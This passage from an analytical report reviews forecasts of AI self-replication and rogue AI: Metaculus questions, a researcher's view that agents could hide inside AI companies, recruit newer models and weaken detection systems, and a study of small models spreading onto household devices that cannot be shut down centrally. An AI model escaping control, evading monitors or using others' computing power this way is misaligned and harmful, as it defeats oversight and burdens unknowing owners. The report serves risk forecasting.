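| Rogue AI emerges | Before 2031 | 21% | Unclear from the label |

The last two figures would contradict each other if every self-spreading AI counted as rogue, since a probability of 82% by 2030 can't fall to 21% a year later. The forecasters may be using "rogue" to mean something much more serious than self-spreading, or different people may be answering the two questions. Either way, someone who quoted only one figure as the chance of rogue replication could seem very alarmed or fairly relaxed, depending on which they chose.

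Some forecasts concern when a model will be able to replicate autonomously, rather than when one will do so. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median of 5 November 2026 in early 2025, with the middle half of the distribution running from December 2025 to October 2027. Only two people had contributed, so the forecast deserves little weight. A model may also be able to replicate long before anyone launches it or it escapes.

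In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the attack, wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thought such agents might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would unknowingly pay for the computing power, so the agents would have no sponsor and would never face a seller's identity check.

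*Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, an anonymous website, gave much more exact forecasts, but they were much less convincing. It used news reports to score AI agents on ten abilities, including obtaining resources, replicating and earning money. In June 2026 it put agents 60% of the way to sustaining themselves and projected 75% by 16 August and 100% by 1 December. The site assumed that scores could only rise, so its projection was bound to reach 100% eventually. No self-sustaining agent was publicly known by that December date. The site also combined all ten scores into one index, which did not distinguish an agent spending its owner's money from one that had earned its own.

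*Personality Self-Replicators* made a looser prediction in March 2026 about agents that copy only their text files. Its author expected to see cases of such agents spreading outside human control "before too long", counting cases where an owner isn't paying attention. The author also considered it plausible that, within about a year, somebody would build a working service where agents could run without a human directly controlling the host, and suggested that financial companies decide in advance when signs of such an agent should lead to stricter KYC checks.

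Zhou and Freeman's own forecast involves no seller. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's replication ability by the end of 2026, and think self-replicating AIs may be able to run on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes soon afterwards. In their tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Self-replicating AIs of this kind would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double, but nobody could switch them off from a central point.

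If the number of devices doubled every three days, it would grow from one to 50 in about 17 days. A person would probably have to release the first copy, which the Metaculus criteria allow. Most of the devices would belong to different households, so the ownership rule would be easy to meet. The 50-device question could therefore resolve as yes without the AI having to open an account or pay a bill.
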